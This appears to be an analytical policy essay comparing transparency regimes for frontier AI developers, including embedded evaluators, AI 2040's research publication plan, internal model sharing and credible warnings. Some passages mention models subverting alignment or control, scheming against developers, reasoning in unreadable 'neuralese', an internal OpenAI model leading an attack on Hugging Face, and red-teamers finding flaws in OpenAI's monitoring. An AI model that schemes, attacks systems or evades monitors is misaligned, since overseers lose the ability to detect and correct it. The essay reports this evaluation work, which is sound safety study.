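Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a middle way between publication and secrecy, which Outlook India summarizes in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would first give independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last, and Amodei expected it to be much harder. Anthropic adopted the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow.

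Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company prefers evaluators to full publication. The company considers some information, such as facts about compute and training, too commercially sensitive to publish, and some could help malicious users. A few evaluators can examine this material in detail and give the public a summary of their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

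Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, though the company says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted text.

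Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

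In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced its own program with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these organizations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest staff commitment in the public accounts. Six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

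Critics argue that this is much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't provide the employee-level access in Altman's pledge. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

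Fear of competitors shaped these terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about leaking trade secrets, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV. One person familiar with the talks said the same information could be both valuable intellectual property and evidence about a model's risks. The companies faced a commercial version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections.

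Another concern is that each company chooses its own evaluators. But METR has published harsh conclusions after seeing non-public material. METR (2026) wrote of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR also reports that in October, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

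All these arrangements are voluntary. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that legislation should include embedded evaluators and requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. It should also include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and ways to pace the frontier. Not every company that accepts evaluators wants such requirements in law. Axios reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts.

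### What an evaluator's report can tell rivals

Evaluators can keep a company's methods secret and still reveal how fast it is progressing. METR based its November finding about Anthropic's doubled speed on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. That review was separate from the embedded program but used the same kind of access.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had redacted a lot, partly because explaining the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was accelerating but not how. In the race models, such news can make a close rival less careful even without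 technical detail, though there is no evidence yet of how rivals reacted. Politicians and the public also learned of the acceleration, which they could hardly have established themselves.

OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. If several companies published such figures, each would learn about the others, but if only one does, its rivals learn about it without sharing their own figures.

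### Whether an evaluator could confirm a pause

In 2026, METR examined four rival AI companies without passing one company's secrets to another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

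A similar arrangement could support a joint pause, if the evaluator visited each company and announced which ones had stopped training.

The evaluators currently study risks and safeguards, and neither company has asked them to certify that it has stopped training. They may still be well placed to notice whether it has. ITPro reports that METR's two assessments at OpenAI concentrate on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. But an assessor with access only to particular systems can't rule out training elsewhere.

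Measures against leaks would also make it harder for METR to compare companies. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. This separation should make it harder for Anthropic's secrets to reach a competitor through METR, but the teams would need permission to combine their conclusions, even if they kept their evidence separate.

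Embedded evaluators could start by checking a smaller promise, such as Anthropic's to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. They could confirm the dates without revealing anything about the model, and rivals could then decide whether to copy the rule, knowing that Anthropic follows it.

### AI 2040's plan to publish nearly everything

*AI 2040*, a governance plan from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, goes much further. It recommends "total research transparency", under which all frontier projects would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments almost immediately. They would keep model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details secret. The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and can each check how the other uses its chips.

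Research would take place in special data centers under American and Chinese supervision. Anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on unfinished models and see how training was going. Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would help protect the weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than 11 days to copy out, even if a thief could use the whole connection. The limit would hardly slow the publication of algorithms, since it would still allow roughly 170,000 words of text every second.

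The plan compares this with two more secretive regimes. In "filtered transparency", auditors from both countries work inside the data centers and publish partly redacted reports, and researchers can come and go. In "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors live on site and can't leave or send information out. The plan gives rough guesses of how much of the progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under each. The last column of the table converts these guesses into months, assuming for simplicity that a given share of the algorithms is worth the same share of a year's progress.

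| Regime | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms leaked | Months of progress leaked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% | 8.0 |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors; the public gets redacted reports | About 47% | 5.6 |
| Algorithmic security | People confined to the site | About 14% | 1.7 |

The paper says its estimates do not come from security experts and welcomes better ones. If they are roughly right, full publication adds only 20 percentage points to what would leak under filtered transparency, because researchers would carry ideas out in their heads anyway.

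Supporters of publication accept the leak mainly because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Governments would have to decide which capabilities and methods are too dangerous. If only AI companies and a few officials could see the evidence, officials would depend on experts with a large financial interest in the answer. Publication would let independent researchers find mistakes in a company's safety arguments, and many more people could work on alignment with the latest models. It would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model with hidden loyalties, since outsiders could follow every step of its training.

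According to the paper, keeping algorithms secret from the most capable states would be extremely difficult, so it prefers to limit how many new algorithms anyone develops. It also welcomes faster catch-up because this would keep any one company or country from controlling the most powerful AI, though other writers treat faster catch-up as a danger.

They acknowledge some drawbacks. A company that had to publish every result might avoid safety research that could embarrass it. Leading companies would object to losing their advantage, and much of the US government would probably object to showing its rivals so much.

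### Opening internal models to rivals

Another proposal, called internal model transparency, would require less disclosure. Once a laboratory began using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at other laboratories use it too. They would get the model's answers but not its weights or the methods used to build it.

Its author wants to weaken the incentive for recursive self-improvement. Suppose Anthropic builds an excellent coding model and uses it to develop a better scientific model than Google DeepMind's. Under this rule, Google DeepMind could use the same coding model. If it also had better scientific data, it might then build the better scientific model, even though Anthropic had paid to develop the coding model. Each company would therefore have a reason to let others develop research tools and spend its own money elsewhere. The author notes that companies already guard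 the advantage their own tools give them. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

The author concedes that in the short term the rule "likely speeds up aggregate AI progress", because laggards would rejoin the race. Suppose an internal model makes its owner's research 50 percent faster, and the nearest rival is six months behind. Over six months without sharing, the leader makes nine months of ordinary progress and the rival makes six, so the gap grows to nine months. With sharing, both make nine months of progress and the gap stays at six. Their combined progress rises from 15 months to 18, but the frontier moves no faster until the rival overtakes or the leader changes its plans. The leader might slow down because it has lost an advantage, or speed up because the rival is closer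 than it would be without sharing.

The rule would also give rivals many more answers from the best models for distillation. A laboratory could evade the rule by offering outsiders a weakened model, charging an absurd price or, if the rule covered only widely used models, restricting its strongest model to a small team. The author thinks regulators could solve the first two problems, but admits that the US government currently lacks most of the technical capacity to check.

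In return, rival safety teams could look for dangers the owner had missed. An internal OpenAI model led the attack on Hugging Face, and the author argues that Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found the model's faults if they could have tested it.

### Whether sharing removes the reason to race

Both proposals assume that companies race largely to own better algorithms or research tools. *AI 2040* calls algorithms the companies' main competitive advantage and argues that nobody would race for a discovery that everyone else would get immediately.

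The argument is strongest for discoveries that are worth having only because rivals lack them. The plan's example is "neuralese", reasoning by a model in a form people can't read. Many researchers think readable reasoning makes models safer, but each company has an incentive to study neuralese in case a competitor does. With full publication, each company could see that no other was studying it, and none could keep the benefit to itself.

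Some discoveries would still be worth funding even if the company had to publish them at once. Suppose a new training method costs $2 billion to find and would raise the whole industry's profits by $6 billion. If companies share that gain in proportion to how many of the world's chips they have, a company with half the chips would gain $3 billion, so it would still do the research. A company with a tenth of the chips would gain only $600 million and would wait for another company to find the method. Two companies with 40 percent each would gain $2.4 billion apiece, but each would prefer the other to pay for the research, which might delay it.

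These made-up figures illustrate how sharing weakens the motive most for companies with few chips. Bostrom likewise expected the owners of complementary assets to keep investing under openness. Companies that could no longer compete on secret algorithms might instead buy more chips, which could also speed up frontier progress.

Data would remain valuable as well. *AI 2040* keeps much of the training data secret. It estimates that 67 percent of the progress in algorithms would be published, and the unpublished third probably includes many improvements to datasets. The proposal for internal model transparency similarly concedes that companies would keep improving coding models even if rivals could use them for research, because these models earn a lot of money from customers.

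A weaker motive to make discoveries doesn't necessarily slow progress, because more people can build on each one. In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, sharing code reduced participants' effort but produced the best program. *AI 2040* relies on governments to limit progress directly and treats publication as a second defense. Without those limits, publishing nearly everything might not slow the frontier at all.

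### When rivals believe a warning

A company might also disclose information to persuade its rivals that they should all slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines why rivals might not believe what the company discloses. In the model, two laboratories each have private evidence about the danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

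Rivals have reason to distrust a laboratory's warnings, because it could exaggerate a danger to slow them down. In the paper's model, selective disclosure meant to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new type of AI system is dangerous. A test always raises an alarm if the system is dangerous, and does so 5 percent of the time if it is safe. After one alarming result from a test chosen in advance, the rival should put the chance of danger at about 90 percent. But if the laboratory could have run 20 independent tests of this kind and shown only the worst result, it would have had a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false alarm from a safe system. In that case, the same alarming result should raise the rival's estimate to only 40 percent.

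Warnings would therefore be more believable if developers had to publish all the results of agreed tests than if they could choose which results to publish. SB 53 does little to solve this problem because it lets developers choose the tests.

According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself, because the laboratory then gains little by exaggerating. Internal model transparency would help by letting rivals repeat the tests on the same model. An evaluator that both companies trusted might serve as a substitute, without giving either company access to the other's systems.

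Even a warning that everyone believes may not change what they do. The model also produces a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories set too high a threshold of risk for acting because they are afraid of losing their place in the race. Compelling evidence then fails to start joint safety work. A rival that is nearly level with the leader is probably best able to check a warning, but it may also be least willing to fall behind.

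The paper also assesses whether laboratories could game current warning systems. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming, which is when an AI system secretly works against its developers.

### Whether every rival has to disclose

A disclosure duty that covers only some competitors gives the others information without requiring any in return. This matters little if the duty covers a short summary of risks, but a great deal if it covers algorithms or access to internal models. If only American laboratories had to share their internal models with one another, Chinese laboratories could keep automating their research in private while the American leaders lost some of their incentive to automate theirs. According to the proposal, a rule for American companies alone would still help, since those companies mainly race one another, and China would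 probably accept an extension because laboratories that are behind benefit from sharing.

American officials may be unwilling to take that risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Public evidence that Chinese developers were also holding back might weaken this objection, but no American state can require them to provide it.

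The next table sets out the five regimes by their main design choices.

| Regime | Recipient | Delay | Detail | Who has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports under the state laws | Everyone | Until release | Summaries of risks and safeguards | Large developers above the compute threshold |
| Confidential reports to a state office | Officials | Three months by default | Summaries of risks from internal models | The same large developers |
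| Embedded evaluators | A few outsiders, then the public | None for evaluators; varies for the public | Extensive for evaluators; conclusions for the public | Companies that volunteer |
| Internal model transparency | Rival laboratories | None once internal use begins | Use of the model, without weights or methods | American laboratories, perhaps also Chinese ones |
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Almost none | Nearly all research except weights and much of the data | All frontier projects, under a US–China agreement |

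The effects in the final table are judgements based on the evidence and models discussed so far.

| Regime | Frontier pace | Catch-up | Caution | Coordinated restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports under the state laws | Little change | Slightly faster | Slightly higher or lower, depending on what rivals learn | Little help, because nothing shows that training has stopped |
| Confidential reports to a state office | Almost no change | Almost no change | Slightly higher if officials respond to what they read | Almost no help unless officials can publish a verdict or stop a developer |
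| Embedded evaluators | Little change, unless their findings alarm rivals | Slightly faster at most | Probably higher | Potentially strong, if they can certify a pause at every major rival |
| Internal model transparency | Uncertain; slower later if leaders invest less | Much faster | Uncertain: outsiders find more faults, but rivals are closer | Mixed: warnings are easier to check, but more developers have to agree |
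| Total research transparency, without limits on progress | Uncertain | Much faster | Uncertain, for the same reasons | Cheating is easier to see, but more developers have to agree |
| Total research transparency, with *AI 2040*'s limits | Slower, mainly because of the limits | Much faster | Higher | Strong, if the United States and China both comply |
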